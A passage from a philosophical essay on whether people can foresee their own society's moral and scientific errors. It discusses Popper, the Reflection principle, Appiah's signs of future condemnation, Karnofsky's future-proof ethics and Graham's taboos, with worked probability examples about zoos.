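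Even so, the share of tested treatments that fail is a poor guide to the share of all treatments that are useless, because researchers have reason to test the ones they doubt. Suppose doctors use a thousand treatments, of which a hundred do nothing. Researchers might test a hundred of the thousand and find that forty are useless. Then 40% of the tested treatments would have failed, although only 10% of all treatments were useless. The new trials can also be wrong, so a reversal may itself be reversed.

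### What is likeliest to change

Physicists can expect to revise at least one of two extremely successful theories, general relativity and quantum theory, because they conflict. Magnus and Callender mention that general relativity treats the geometry of space and time as changing with what space and time contain, while quantum theory treats that geometry as fixed. Physicists do not yet know which theory they will have to revise, or what will replace it.

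The philosopher John Worrall, whose view Roush summarises, argues that when physicists replace a fundamental theory, they usually keep much of its mathematics. For example, they abandoned the aether but kept many of the equations. If he is right, later physicists will probably keep most of the equations that work today, at least as good approximations, but change their account of what the equations describe.

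Scientists may also drop a theory without finding it foolish. In *Discarded theories* (2019), K. Brad Wray argues that every theory represents only part of the world, and that researchers eventually turn to questions it was not meant to answer. He expects scientists to discard many present theories for that reason. If they do, later generations might regard people today much as engineers regard Newton, whose mechanics they still use although they know it is inexact.

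The present beliefs most likely to be overturned are probably recent findings that rest on a few studies, claims about treatments that nobody has tested properly, speculative ideas such as superstring theory, and accounts of what the world is fundamentally made of. Beliefs that scientists have checked in many independent ways are much safer. It would be very surprising to learn that there are no atoms, that germs do not cause disease or that Halley's comet is a fire in the atmosphere.

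Moral beliefs are much harder to sort in this way, because nothing in morality works quite like the bright spot that confirmed Fresnel's theory. People can sometimes test part of a moral belief. If they defend a harsh law by predicting that crime will rise without it, a government can repeal the law and see whether crime rises. But two people who agree on every crime figure may still disagree about how much harshness a given fall in crime would justify.

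The comparison with science weakens the case for confidence in present moral beliefs more than the case against them. Realists about science can at least point to things that present theories can do and earlier ones could not, such as predict when a comet will return. People who think their morals are better than the Romans' can point to no such independent success, because any measure of moral success, such as less suffering or more freedom, already relies on some of the values in dispute.

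Vickers's standard might apply in part to moral questions, with agreement in a large and diverse community taking the place of successful prediction. It would at least expose some false consensus. A survey of slaveholders in eighteenth-century South Carolina might well have found 95% agreement that slavery was just, but a survey that included the people they enslaved would not have.

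## What can and cannot be known in advance about one's own errors

Slaveholders could not have learned of an objection nobody had thought of yet, even from a survey that included enslaved people. The philosopher Karl Popper believed that people logically cannot know future ideas in advance, and he used this to argue that nobody can predict the course of history.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued against the belief that history follows laws that allow people to forecast it, as Marx forecast the end of capitalism. He called this belief historicism. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict history. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blogger quotes his defence of the second premise: if knowledge really does grow, "we cannot anticipate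 today what we shall know only tomorrow". If anyone knew it today, it would already be part of today's knowledge.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) uses the example of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who predicted mass starvation. Malthus compared population growth with the food supply, but he could not have known what farmers would later learn about growing more food.

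In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre repeats a story of Popper's. In the Old Stone Age, someone predicts to a companion that the wheel will be invented within ten years. The companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, a hub and some spokes, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody is going to invent it later.

MacIntyre applies this only to radically new concepts. Anyone who knew about birds and machines could combine the two to predict a flying machine. He also means only well-grounded predictions, since a lucky guess can be about anything. He extends the argument beyond science. He thinks nobody could have predicted Greek tragedy or Martin Luther's doctrine that faith alone justifies a sinner, and the same would be true of a radically new moral idea.

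### What people can predict about a discovery

The Stone Age forecaster could have avoided the problem by predicting that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads. That prediction names the subject of a discovery without giving its content. Seneca made this kind of prediction about comets when he listed the questions that later astronomers would answer, without answering them himself. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set.

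People can sometimes predict the date of a discovery too. Doctors who start a large trial of a treatment usually know roughly when they will learn whether it works, and they already know what the possible results are. Most discoveries are much harder to date, but that is a practical difficulty, and the story of the wheel has no bearing on it.

Popper's argument also cannot show that any unforeseen discovery will ever come. Mises Wire compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. The reason to expect unforeseen discoveries is that there have been so many of them. This is reasoning from experience, like Williams's argument from other societies, and it can be very strong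 without being a logical proof.

MacIntyre thought he could prove that no computer program could pick out any of the unproved formulas that mathematicians would prove within ten years. He inferred this from the logician Alonzo Church's theorem that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every formula of arithmetic, whether it is provable. This seems to be a mistake, because the theorem only rules out a procedure that sorts every formula correctly. A program that had to find only some provable formulas could search for proofs.

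The history of Church's theorem shows that mathematicians can know which question a discovery will settle without knowing the answer. In 1928 the German mathematician David Hilbert asked for a procedure that could decide whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid. He hoped that one existed, but in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that none does.

Popper thought some social prediction was possible. He accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions, and claimed only to have refuted the possibility of predicting events that new knowledge might affect. Sandberg's *Popper vs macrohistory* (2021) argues that even this limited critique goes too far.

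The argument applies to only some predictions about moral errors, because many moral corrections need no new concept. Some people objected to slavery long before anyone abolished it, and an eighteenth-century slaveholder who had heard their objections could have predicted that later people would accept them. If Nagel is right about freedom of religion, a medieval bishop could not have made a similar prediction about the persecution of heretics, because the ideas behind the later verdict did not exist yet. Some present practices may be like that persecution in this respect, and nobody can identify them in advance.

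Describing a wheel in enough detail amounts to inventing it, but people can describe a moral belief in any amount of detail without holding it. Someone could explain exactly why zoos might be wrong, predict that everybody will think they are wrong by 2100, and still take their children to the zoo with a clear conscience. They would contradict themselves only if they predicted that everybody would *know* that zoos are wrong, since nobody can know something false.

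Popper had another reason to distrust long forecasts, which does not depend on new knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, he thought that astronomers can predict eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and human society is neither. He also distinguished laws from trends, which may reverse when conditions change. Someone who expects moral concern to keep widening because it has widened for two centuries is therefore relying on a trend.

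A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx and take steps to prevent the revolution he predicted. A prediction that people will one day condemn zoos might instead help to bring that about, if it encouraged campaigners against zoos.

### Why people cannot name their own present errors

The English philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that there is something absurd about saying "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining". The sentence could easily be true, for instance if the speaker is in a room without windows. But by saying that it is raining, the speaker implies that they believe it, and then they deny believing it.

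Moral errors work the same way. Suppose Ruth thinks zoos are permissible, but they are in fact wrong. Then the statement "zoos are wrong, and Ruth does not believe that they are" is true. Her brother can believe it, and Ruth can come to believe it next year, in the past tense, if she changes her mind. But she cannot rationally believe it now, because she would have to believe that zoos are wrong, and that would make the second half of the statement false.

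The philosopher Roy Sorensen studied such statements in *Blindspots* (1988). PhilArchive's summary of the book defines a blindspot as a consistent proposition that certain people cannot rationally accept, even though it might be true. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Jordan Dodd explicitly defines a blindspot in this sense as belonging to a particular person at a particular time. A society's blind spot is different. White South Carolina's was slavery itself, whereas the Sorensen blindspot of each slaveholder who thought slavery just was the statement "Slavery is unjust and I do not believe it".

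The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher was interested in truths that people can know to exist but cannot identify. There must be ideas that have never occurred to anybody, but no one can give an example, because anyone who tried would have had the idea. Unrecognised errors are a little easier to deal with, because someone can mention one without anyone accepting that it is an error. Williams could therefore list possible catastrophes, and a real one might be on his list even if his readers considered every item and remained unconvinced.

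Some errors may never be discovered. Suppose that zoos are wrong and that nobody will ever know it. Nobody could know both of these things, because if anyone knew that zoos are wrong, it would be false that nobody ever knows it. This reasoning underlies the puzzle that Brogaard and Salerno (2025) discuss in *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* as a problem for philosophers who hold that every truth is knowable. If there are errors that no generation will discover, then no generation can know which ones they are.

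People can still say that they have made errors without naming them. In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who has checked and believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. Suppose the book makes 200 independent claims and she is 99% sure of each. The chance that all 200 are true is only about 13%, so the admission is reasonable. But she believes all 200 claims and also that at least one of them is false, and those beliefs cannot all be true.

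According to an abstract on PhilArchive, philosophers have often presented this *preface paradox* as a case in which it is rational to hold inconsistent beliefs. The inconsistency disappears if the author reports credences instead, because she can consistently be 99% sure of each claim and 87% sure that there is a mistake somewhere. It arises when she rounds these figures up and calls each one a belief.

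The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes Moore's paradox as nested inside the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in her book but apologises in the preface for its errors. If she wrote "the claim on page 40 is false, though I believe it", she would be making the kind of absurd statement Moore described. If she became convinced that the claim was false, she would correct it, and it would no longer be one of the errors she was apologising for.

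She can also say where in the book a mistake is likely. Suppose she wrote the sixth chapter in a hurry and is only 95% sure of each of its twenty claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that the chapter contains at least one mistake is about 64%. She can reasonably tell her readers to expect a mistake in chapter six while remaining fairly confident about each claim in it. Similarly, doctors can expect some of their untested treatments to fail even if they have good reason to prescribe each one.

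### What follows from expecting condemnation

Suppose Ruth is sure that by next year she will have read excellent arguments against zoos that leave her 60% confident that zoos are wrong. It would be odd for her to be only 10% confident today. If she already knows that good arguments will persuade her, she seems to have a reason to change her mind now.

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for such cases, which he called *Reflection*. In symbols, it is:

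Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

A person should believe A to degree r now, on the supposition that they will later believe it to degree r. People who don't know what they will later think should average the possible degrees of belief, weighting each by how likely it is. Someone who is equally likely to end up 80% or 20% sure of A should be 50% sure of it today.

Ruth can reason about later judges much as she would about her future self, if she has a view about how reliable they will be. Suppose she is 90% sure that zoos are permissible, and thinks later judges will condemn nine out of ten wrong practices and clear nine out of ten permissible ones.

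These judges could condemn zoos in two ways. Zoos may be wrong and the judges notice, which has a probability of 10% × 90%, or 9%. Or zoos may be permissible and the judges mistakenly condemn them, which has a probability of 90% × 10%, also 9%. So Ruth must put the chance of condemnation at 18%.

Half of that 18% chance comes from cases where the later judges are mistaken, so if she learned that they would condemn zoos, she should become 50% sure that zoos are wrong. If she learned that they would approve, her credence that zoos are wrong should fall from 10% to about 1%. The average of these two credences, weighted by their chances of 18% and 82%, is her original 10%. Learning the later verdict would probably make her a little more confident that zoos are acceptable and might make her much less confident, but she cannot expect it, on balance, to push her in either direction.

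Suppose Ruth says, as people often do, that later generations will probably be appalled by zoos, and by "probably" she means 60%. She also thinks there is a 90% chance they will be appalled if zoos are wrong, and a 10% chance if zoos are not wrong. If *w* is her credence that zoos are wrong, then 0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.6, so *w* is 62.5%. She should therefore think that zoos are more likely wrong than not.

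She can avoid this by trusting the judges less, but she has to trust them much less. If she keeps her 90% confidence in zoos and assumes that the judges are equally accurate about right and wrong practices, their accuracy must be 37.5%. This is worse than a coin toss, so their condemnation would count slightly in favour of zoos. A more natural assumption is that they are too eager to condemn. They might still catch 90% of wrong practices, but they would also have to condemn about 57% of permissible ones. Their condemnation of zoos would then raise her credence that zoos are wrong from 10% to only 15%.

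The table below gives the results for other starting points, with judges who are 90% accurate either way.

| Ruth's credence that a practice is wrong | Chance that later judges condemn it | Chance that their condemnation would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 79% |
| 62.5% | 60% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% |

With judges like these, the chance of condemnation is always between 10% and 90%, whatever Ruth thinks of the practice. People who say that later generations are certain to condemn something must therefore think the judges are more accurate than this or more inclined to condemn.

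Finally, suppose Ruth holds the same views about fifteen independent practices. The chance that later judges condemn at least one of them is 1 − 0.82^15, or about 95%, although she is 90% sure of each. On average they would condemn 2.7 of the fifteen, half of them mistakenly. They have about a 76% chance of rightly condemning at least one practice, and the same chance of wrongly condemning at least one.

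On these figures, the popular prediction looks safe but rather uninformative. Williams calculated a 54% chance of at least one real catastrophe for someone 95% sure about each issue. At the same confidence, and with the same 90% accurate judges, the chance of at least one condemnation is about 90%, but about two thirds of the condemnations would be mistaken. People who are confident in their own society should still expect later generations to criticise it, and expect much of the criticism to be unfair.

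### When a later opinion deserves less weight

Reflection cannot hold without exception. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards the rocks, but this gave him no reason to want that beforehand, and he had his crew tie him to the mast. According to van Fraassen (1995), most of his critics' examples resembled that story. The abstract of *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) reports a general consensus that the principle does not bind people whose reasoning is less than ideal.

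The exceptions matter because later generations might go wrong in the same ways. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sorts them into six types. One involves an imaginary drug, LSQ, which makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. A person who is about to take it should not start believing this now. Another involves forgetting. Someone eating spaghetti tonight may remember next year only that they have it for one dinner in ten, and so be 10% sure that they had it tonight. They should not be only 10% sure while they are eating it. Later generations may likewise have to guess at facts about the present that people today can see.

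Briggs concludes that Reflection holds in full only for people who are certain that whatever they come to accept as evidence will be true and that they will respond to it rationally. Everyone else should estimate how far their later opinion is likely to exceed what the evidence supports, and subtract that amount.

You are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, has seen how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will completely believe whatever he tells you. If he says heads, you will be certain of heads, but you should not treat that future certainty as knowledge. There is a 10% chance that he is guessing, and a guess is right half the time, so the correct probability of heads is 95%. Ruth makes the same sort of correction with the later judges, but she has to subtract 50 percentage points instead of five.

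Van Fraassen had defended Reflection with an argument about betting. Someone about to take LSQ might sell you, for 10p, a ticket that pays £100 if they can fly, because they think the chance is one in a thousand. After taking the drug they would gladly buy it back for £99, a predictable loss of £98.90. The argument takes a guaranteed loss of this kind as a sign of irrationality.

Briggs thinks it can also be a sign of "self-doubt", the suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent. Moore's paradox helps to explain how self-doubt differs from incoherence. Ruth cannot suppose that zoos are both wrong and not wrong. She can easily suppose that zoos are wrong and that she does not believe it, though she cannot rationally believe the two together. Self-doubt is like the second case, since people who suspect that their beliefs conflict may be right.

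A harder case is that of a scientist at a small-town university who has strong evidence for a major discovery but knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs, for good reasons, within three months. The philosopher Luc Bovens used this example as an objection to Reflection, arguing that expecting contrary evidence is different from having it. Briggs replies that if the scientist expects the evidence to be true and not misleading, she should lower her confidence immediately. This seems right, because the record of other small-town scientists is already evidence about her. Similarly, someone who says that zoos are fine, but that better-informed people will have good reasons to disagree, has more or less admitted that zoos are probably not fine.

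Changes in standards are the closest match to changes in morality. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is considering a university where every professor holds that people may choose what to believe, and who is 90% sure of becoming religious there. This prediction is a very good reason to believe in God now if the university would teach the student to notice evidence that agnostics miss, but no reason if it would corrupt the student's judgement. The university might do some of both, in which case the prediction deserves partial weight.

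Anyone who predicts a change in moral opinion has to consider two explanations for it. Ruth's great-grandchildren may grow up condemning zoos because their teachers have shown them something about animals that Ruth overlooks. Their condemnation may instead be *moral drift*, a change in moral opinion that does not track moral truth or better reasons. Ruth might be equally sure of the prediction in either case, and she has to decide how likely each explanation is before she can work out what the prediction implies about zoos.

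### Correcting one's society and correcting oneself

People often find it easy to say what their society will one day be ashamed of, but hard to say the same about themselves. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that solitary confinement is wrong, though only a fifth of people in her country agree with her. According to the table, she should think it 82% likely that later judges will condemn it. She can also say without paradox, as reformers often do, that solitary confinement is wrong and that most people around her do not believe it.

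Someone who expects later judges to be accurate should expect public opinion to move towards her own. She can foresee this because Reflection connects her present credence with her own later credences, not with what her neighbours think now. But when she foresees a correction to her own view, her view changes at once. To be 82% sure that judges who are right 90% of the time will condemn zoos, she would already have to be 90% sure that zoos are wrong.

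She may be able to predict changes in her behaviour, though. She might already believe that zoos are wrong but still visit one every summer because her children love the penguins. She could then predict quite confidently that she will stop. If Appiah is right that the British knew the slave trade was wrong for decades before they abolished it, many of them could have foreseen abolition as a change in what they did rather than in what they believed.

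The expected verdict of later generations adds no support to a reformer's cause if the reformer derived it from her own confidence in that cause. Ruth got her 82% from her own 90%, so if she cited it as a further reason to oppose solitary confinement, she would be counting her opinion twice. People on both sides of the abortion debate can make the same calculation and conclude that later generations will agree with them.

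Other people are often better placed than Ruth to predict what she will come to think. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of MacIntyre's book, lists four sources of unpredictability in human life: new concepts, people's own future choices, the strategic and half-informed nature of social life, and pure chance. On choices, MacIntyre noticed that people who have not yet made up their minds cannot predict what they will decide, but a friend who knows them well may be able to. Ruth's brother, who has thought zoos wrong for years, may likewise be able to predict that she will come to agree with him, and which argument will persuade her.

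Ruth can adjust for her errors without her brother's help if she knows in which direction she tends to err. Briggs discusses Rational Joe, a character invented by the philosophers Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock. Joe knows that he sometimes misjudges his evidence, but he thinks he is as likely to overrate it as underrate it. The expected errors cancel out, so he has no reason to adjust any of his credences, even though he is sure that some of them are off.

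Beckstead noted that past moral errors did not cancel out in this way. If Ruth decides that people like her tend to be ten points too confident about practices that affect animals, she should lower her confidence in zoos from 90% to 80% now. Her estimate of the chance that later judges will condemn zoos then rises from 18% to 26%. She can make this correction without identifying anything wrong with zoos.

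## Rules for spotting present moral errors

Ruth can lower her confidence in zoos and still not know whether zoos are among her society's errors. Several writers have proposed rules for finding out. The best known come from Appiah's *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, an essay that *The Washington Post* published in 2010. He gives three signs that people will one day condemn a practice:

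1. People have already heard the arguments against it. The case against slavery was centuries old before anyone abolished it.
2. Its defenders seldom make moral arguments. They appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity, as when planters asked how anyone could grow cotton without slaves.
3. Its supporters avoid the details, which Appiah calls "strategic ignorance". People who ate slave-grown sugar did not think about how it reached them, so abolitionists showed them drawings of slave ships.

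He then names four candidates for condemnation: prisons, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people and environmental damage. The blogs Afflictor, Kavvanah and Lake Chalice reprint many of his reasons. By his figures, the United States had 4% of the world's people and 25% of its prisoners. More than 100,000 American inmates suffered sexual abuse each year, and at least 25,000 lived in isolation in "supermax" prisons. People who defend these conditions usually cite cost or the difficulty of reform.

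On meat, he notes that Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, had already argued in the eighteenth century that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. People who eat factory-farmed bacon rarely try to justify it and would rather not hear about the slaughterhouse. On old people, he notes that nearly two million Americans lived in nursing homes and that many others were cut off from their families. In France, about 14,000 old people died in the 2003 heat wave while many families were on holiday. On the environment, he points to Kalmykia in Russia, where bad land management turned green country into Europe's first man-made desert.

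The environment fits his signs least well, because he says that people know what they are doing to the planet. They seem to lack the will to stop, as he thinks the British did in the last decades of the slave trade.

### Testing the signs

Other writers soon applied Appiah's signs to abortion, which he had left out. Patheos' *Today's moral blind spots* calls it the issue that the signs fit most clearly. Opponents of abortion have long made their arguments, and some show people photographs of fetuses much as abolitionists showed them pictures of slave ships. But defenders of abortion do make moral arguments, mainly that a woman has a right to decide what happens in her own body, so on a strict reading of the signs Appiah could leave abortion out.

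He would then have to leave out bans on abortion too, because their supporters also have a moral argument, the fetus's right to life. Yet either allowing abortion or banning it is probably a serious wrong. So a checklist that excludes any practice with a moral defence will exclude some of the most important disputes.

A contributor to the Christian magazine *First Things*, in a post also called *Moral Blind Spots*, thinks Appiah overlooked what the worst past practices had in common, which is that people denied the human value of some group. This would explain why horror at slavery has grown while the campaign for Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, died out. It seems a useful addition, and it fits prisoners and neglected old people well, but it doesn't help with abortion, because the two sides disagree about whether a fetus has that value.

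Another weakness of Appiah's signs is that they can all be present in a practice that later generations accept, such as drinking alcohol. Americans in 1900 had heard the arguments against drinking for generations. Drinkers mostly defended it as a custom or a natural pleasure, and few wanted to think about ruined livers and beaten wives. Yet most people today accept drinking and think Prohibition was a mistake. Appiah mentions Prohibition as a warning that reformers can be wrong, but his signs would not have distinguished it from abolition.

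| Practice | Arguments against it well known? | Defended without moral arguments? | Details avoided? | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying slave-grown sugar, Britain, 1780s | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Condemned |
| Drinking alcohol, United States, 1900 | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Accepted |
| Lynching, American South, 1900 | Yes | No | No | Condemned |
| Burning heretics, Europe, 1250 | Hardly | No | No | Condemned |

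The last two rows show wrongs that people committed out of conviction. Lynch mobs claimed to be doing justice, inquisitors thought they were protecting souls, and crowds came to watch. Several of the horrors in Appiah's opening paragraph are of this kind, including the belief that a father had a *duty* to beat his wife and children. People eventually defended even slavery on moral grounds. In 1837 the South Carolina senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good". The signs work best for wrongs that people profit from and prefer not to discuss.

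Appiah studied practices that ended in disgrace, which can show how often condemned practices have the signs but not how often other practices do. Suppose people are arguing about a hundred practices, and their descendants will condemn ten. If the signs fit eight of those ten and 24 of the other ninety, only eight of the 32 practices with the signs would be condemned. Finding the signs in a practice would raise its chance of condemnation from 10% to 25%. That is a good reason to look harder at the practice, but far from enough to call it "destined" for condemnation, as Appiah does.

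The signs also cannot help with an error that nobody has argued about, such as Williams's second mind in the brain. In a reply to Appiah quoted in Big Think's *The March of Moral Progress*, a blogger at *The Economist* suspected that most of us would be surprised by what our grandchildren condemn.

The signs also give little indication of when a practice will end. Duelling, footbinding and the slave trade all continued long after people had made the arguments against them, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books notes. Oddly, Appiah's list omits honour, which he credits with ending all three. On his theory, a forecaster should also ask whether a practice has begun to embarrass people in front of those whose respect they want.

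### Future-proof ethics

Holden Karnofsky's *Future-proof ethics* attempts a general method. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses Appiah's list of past horrors to argue that common sense has a terrible record in ethics. By common sense he means the feelings about right and wrong that people pick up from those around them. Like Williams, he doubts that people today are much better placed, since they still acquire these feelings the same way. He wants a way of making decisions that would still look good after a great deal of moral progress, and he builds it from three principles.

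*Systemization* means deriving moral judgements from a few principles instead of judging each case by intuition. Intuitions can reflect self-interest, fashion, disgust at unfamiliar people or simple confusion. People can carefully check a few principles for these distortions, but not thousands of intuitions. Karnofsky compares this to physics, where the law of gravitation gives much better predictions than guesswork, especially about unfamiliar objects.

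*Sentientism* is the view that anyone who can feel pleasure or suffering counts morally, including farm animals and perhaps some future computer programs. Karnofsky thinks much moral progress has come from widening the circle of those who count. An Athenian tombstone of the fifth century BCE praises a man who killed seven enemies for bringing sorrow to no one. Plato wanted to widen the circle slightly by stopping Greeks from enslaving other Greeks. Sentientism is meant to widen it to its full extent in one step.

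*Thin utilitarianism* holds that people should be able to weigh any two benefits or harms against each other on one consistent scale, so that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. The economist John Harsanyi showed that something like this follows from a few plausible assumptions. Karnofsky, in *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, gives a simpler argument, in which someone can do only one of several good things for Ann or Ben:

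1. Ben would rather have a few hours at the beach than escape a one-in-100-million risk of dying young. Most people accept a larger risk when they drive three miles to get there.
2. So giving Ben those hours is better than removing the risk.
3. Giving Ann a whole day at the beach is better still.
4. A one-in-100-million chance of giving 100 million people a day each is as good as giving Ann her day for certain, since someone who didn't know which of them was Ann would have the same prospects either way.
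5. So that chance is better than removing Ben's risk. Both have the same odds, so take the odds away, and 100 million days at the beach outweigh one early death.

The third step changes the comparison in a way that is easy to miss. At the start Ben accepts a risk to his life for his own pleasure, but by the end his life is weighed against the pleasure of strangers. Someone who thinks these are morally different can accept that Ann's day is better than Ben's few hours and still reject the conclusion. Karnofsky replies that people who did not know whether they would be Ann or Ben would choose Ann's day. He also limits the theory to choices such as where to give money, and keeps separate rules against lying and breaking promises.

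Together, the three principles suggest that reducing suffering on factory farms could matter more than many causes that feel more pressing, because it affects billions of animals. Appiah reached a similar view of factory farming through different reasoning.

Karnofsky's main evidence that the method beats common sense is the record of Bentham, who died in 1832. Bentham wanted equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts long before most people did. That record is impressive, but it compares one of the most famous utilitarians with the average opinion of his age, and he may be famous partly because his views prevailed. Another utilitarian, the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, wrote a book attacking Mill's views on liberty and the equality of women. Bentham himself spent years promoting a prison that many people now find sinister, the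 Panopticon, whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. Karnofsky concedes that the record may reflect the kind of person who is drawn to these views rather than the views themselves, but he thinks it is still a reason to take such people's present opinions seriously.

The case for systemization has a similar gap. Medieval inquisitors also had a system, and they applied its few deep principles even when the results were unpleasant. Working from a few principles makes each easier to examine, but if one is wrong, the mistake spreads to everything that depends on it. People who follow a jumble of intuitions will contradict themselves, and sometimes the contradiction stops them from acting on a mistaken one. Karnofsky sets aside duty-based theories partly because they offer little guidance on questions such as where to donate. That makes them less useful to a donor, but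 it isn't evidence that they are false.

It is also unclear whose progress the method anticipates. In *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky says that by progress he means changes the reader would count as improvements, not whatever opinion comes next. Someone who thinks animals matter very little would not count growing concern for them as progress. The promise that sentientism is "future-proof" therefore gives that person no reason to adopt it, and they would need to be persuaded by an argument about animals.

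Karnofsky does not firmly hold this view. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he set it out partly to argue against it later, and that sentientism might be its weakest part. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he was less than half persuaded by the thoroughgoing utilitarian view and would let it guide less than half of a large pot of money. He thought ethics was most plausibly "a giant mishmash of different things".

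### Looking for taboos

Appiah and Karnofsky mostly look for wrongs that people tolerate. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham looks for truths that people will not tolerate. Graham (2004), in *What You Can't Say*, compares moral opinions to fashions in clothes, which look absurd in old photographs but which nobody notices at the time. He suggests several ways of noticing them:

- Ask whether you hold any opinion that you would be reluctant to express to your peers. If not, you have probably absorbed your opinions from them. Mapmakers put small errors in their maps to catch copyists, and someone who shares all the errors of the age probably copied them too.
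- Notice which statements get people into trouble, and ask whether they might be true. Galileo got into trouble for saying that the earth moves, but would not have for saying that people in Padua were ten feet tall.
- Listen for labels that people use to dismiss an idea without calling it false, such as "heresy" in the past or "divisive" now.
- Compare present opinions with those of other times and places. If many societies have thought an idea harmless and yours forbids it, yours may be mistaken.
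- Imagine what a well-travelled adult believes that would shock a sheltered teenager, whose head contains all the taboos and little experience to set against them.
- Look for groups that are powerful enough to enforce a taboo but nervous enough to need one.

The test of what gets people into trouble would have worked well in Charleston in 1835, where a mob burned abolitionist pamphlets that had arrived by post. But it misses criticisms that people ignore without forbidding. Nobody gets into much trouble today for saying that prisons are cruel or that factory farming is wrong, so the test would identify none of Appiah's four candidates.

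Punishment is also weak evidence that a statement is true. Graham observes that people get angry about statements that others might believe, and suspects that they get angriest about those they fear might be true. But Germany punishes Holocaust denial because it is a hurtful lie that some people believe. Comparison with other societies can also mislead, since many have thought slavery harmless. Graham would reply that his tests only produce candidates, and that people must still ask whether each one is true. That is fair, but answering that question is the hardest part, and people must do it with judgement that the taboos have shaped.

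A blogger at Reflexiones Finales (2011) objected that the idea is too vague to test, and that societies tighten their standards as often as they relax them. They have become more tolerant of homosexuality, for example, and much less tolerant of sex with children. Someone who looked only for excessive taboos would have missed the second change.

Graham usually advises people who find a forbidden truth to share it only with a few trusted friends. He admits that this loses the benefits of discussion, which Mill thought essential for correcting mistakes.

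### Mapping possible changes

These rules all aim to pick out particular errors. Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism*, instead recommends surveying the ways values might change. Axiology is the theory of what is good and bad, and he defines axiological futurism as a systematic inquiry into the values future societies might hold and how they might move from one set to another. He thinks people who are sure that present values are correct should be interested too, because they will want to protect those values. He also complains that people who study the long-term future often imagine great changes in technology but hardly any in values.

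The map starts from the parts of a moral outlook that can vary, such as which things are good, whose interests count and which goods take priority. For example, a society might care about equality of opportunity, equality of outcome, both or neither. All four positions are considered before anyone judges which is likely.

Among other objections, Danaher answers the charge that such work is hopeless because futurists are notorious for getting things wrong. He replies that he is planning for a range of scenarios, not predicting one. This reply mostly succeeds, but it makes failure hard to recognise, since a wide enough range will nearly always include the scenario that happens.

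A deeper objection is that people cannot imagine a moral outlook other than their own. Danaher admits that readers often resist stories that ask them to endorse a morality they reject. But historians can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston without believing in it themselves, and anthropologists do something similar with foreign values. He thinks the task is harder for those who want to know which future values would be *better*, since they may have to feel the appeal of an outlook as well as describe it.

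The hardest objection to answer is that such studies, like forecasts, may help bring about or prevent the changes they describe. Danaher accepts that this is partly unavoidable in any study of the future, but hopes that seeing many possibilities will make people slower to embrace or reject any one of them. This seems plausible, because people shown several possible outcomes have less reason to assume that one side will win than people given a single confident forecast.

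Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, supports the project but thinks Danaher relies too much on existing lists of goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Sustainability became a widely held value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and privacy has changed from a mainly physical idea to one about information. Values can also disappear. The English once cared morally whether a child's parents were married, and now hardly anyone does. Philosophers who mapped future values from those they already recognised would have missed much of this, because foreseeing a new value, like foreseeing the wheel, requires already having the idea of it.

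He therefore wants to restrict the map to *realistic possibilities*. There must be some positive reason to think a change could happen, such as a mechanism that would produce it or a historical precedent, and not just a lack of reasons to rule it out. Danaher's own example of a possibility not worth considering is a world in which the only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Hopster also suggests looking at the problems societies are about to face, since new moral norms often develop in response to practical difficulties.

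When the purpose is to decide what to do, he would concentrate on the changes that could do the most harm. He takes this from climate science, where knowing which very harmful outcomes are realistic can be more useful than estimating how likely each scenario is. A planner who followed this advice would take seriously the possibility that people will stop caring about privacy, even without knowing whether it is probable. The change is realistic because attitudes to privacy have changed before and technology keeps making privacy easier to give up, and it could allow a bad government to do a great deal of damage.

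## How well changes in moral opinion have been forecast

A planner would also want to know how probable a change in values is, and past forecasts give some idea of how well people can predict one. Jeremy Bentham made one of the best-known forecasts in 1789, in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He observed that the law in many places still treated slaves much as English law treated animals. He wrote that the French had already discovered that black skin was no reason to leave someone at the mercy of a tormentor, and that people might one day see that the number of a creature's legs was no better a reason. He thought "the day may come" when animals acquire the rights that tyranny had kept from them.

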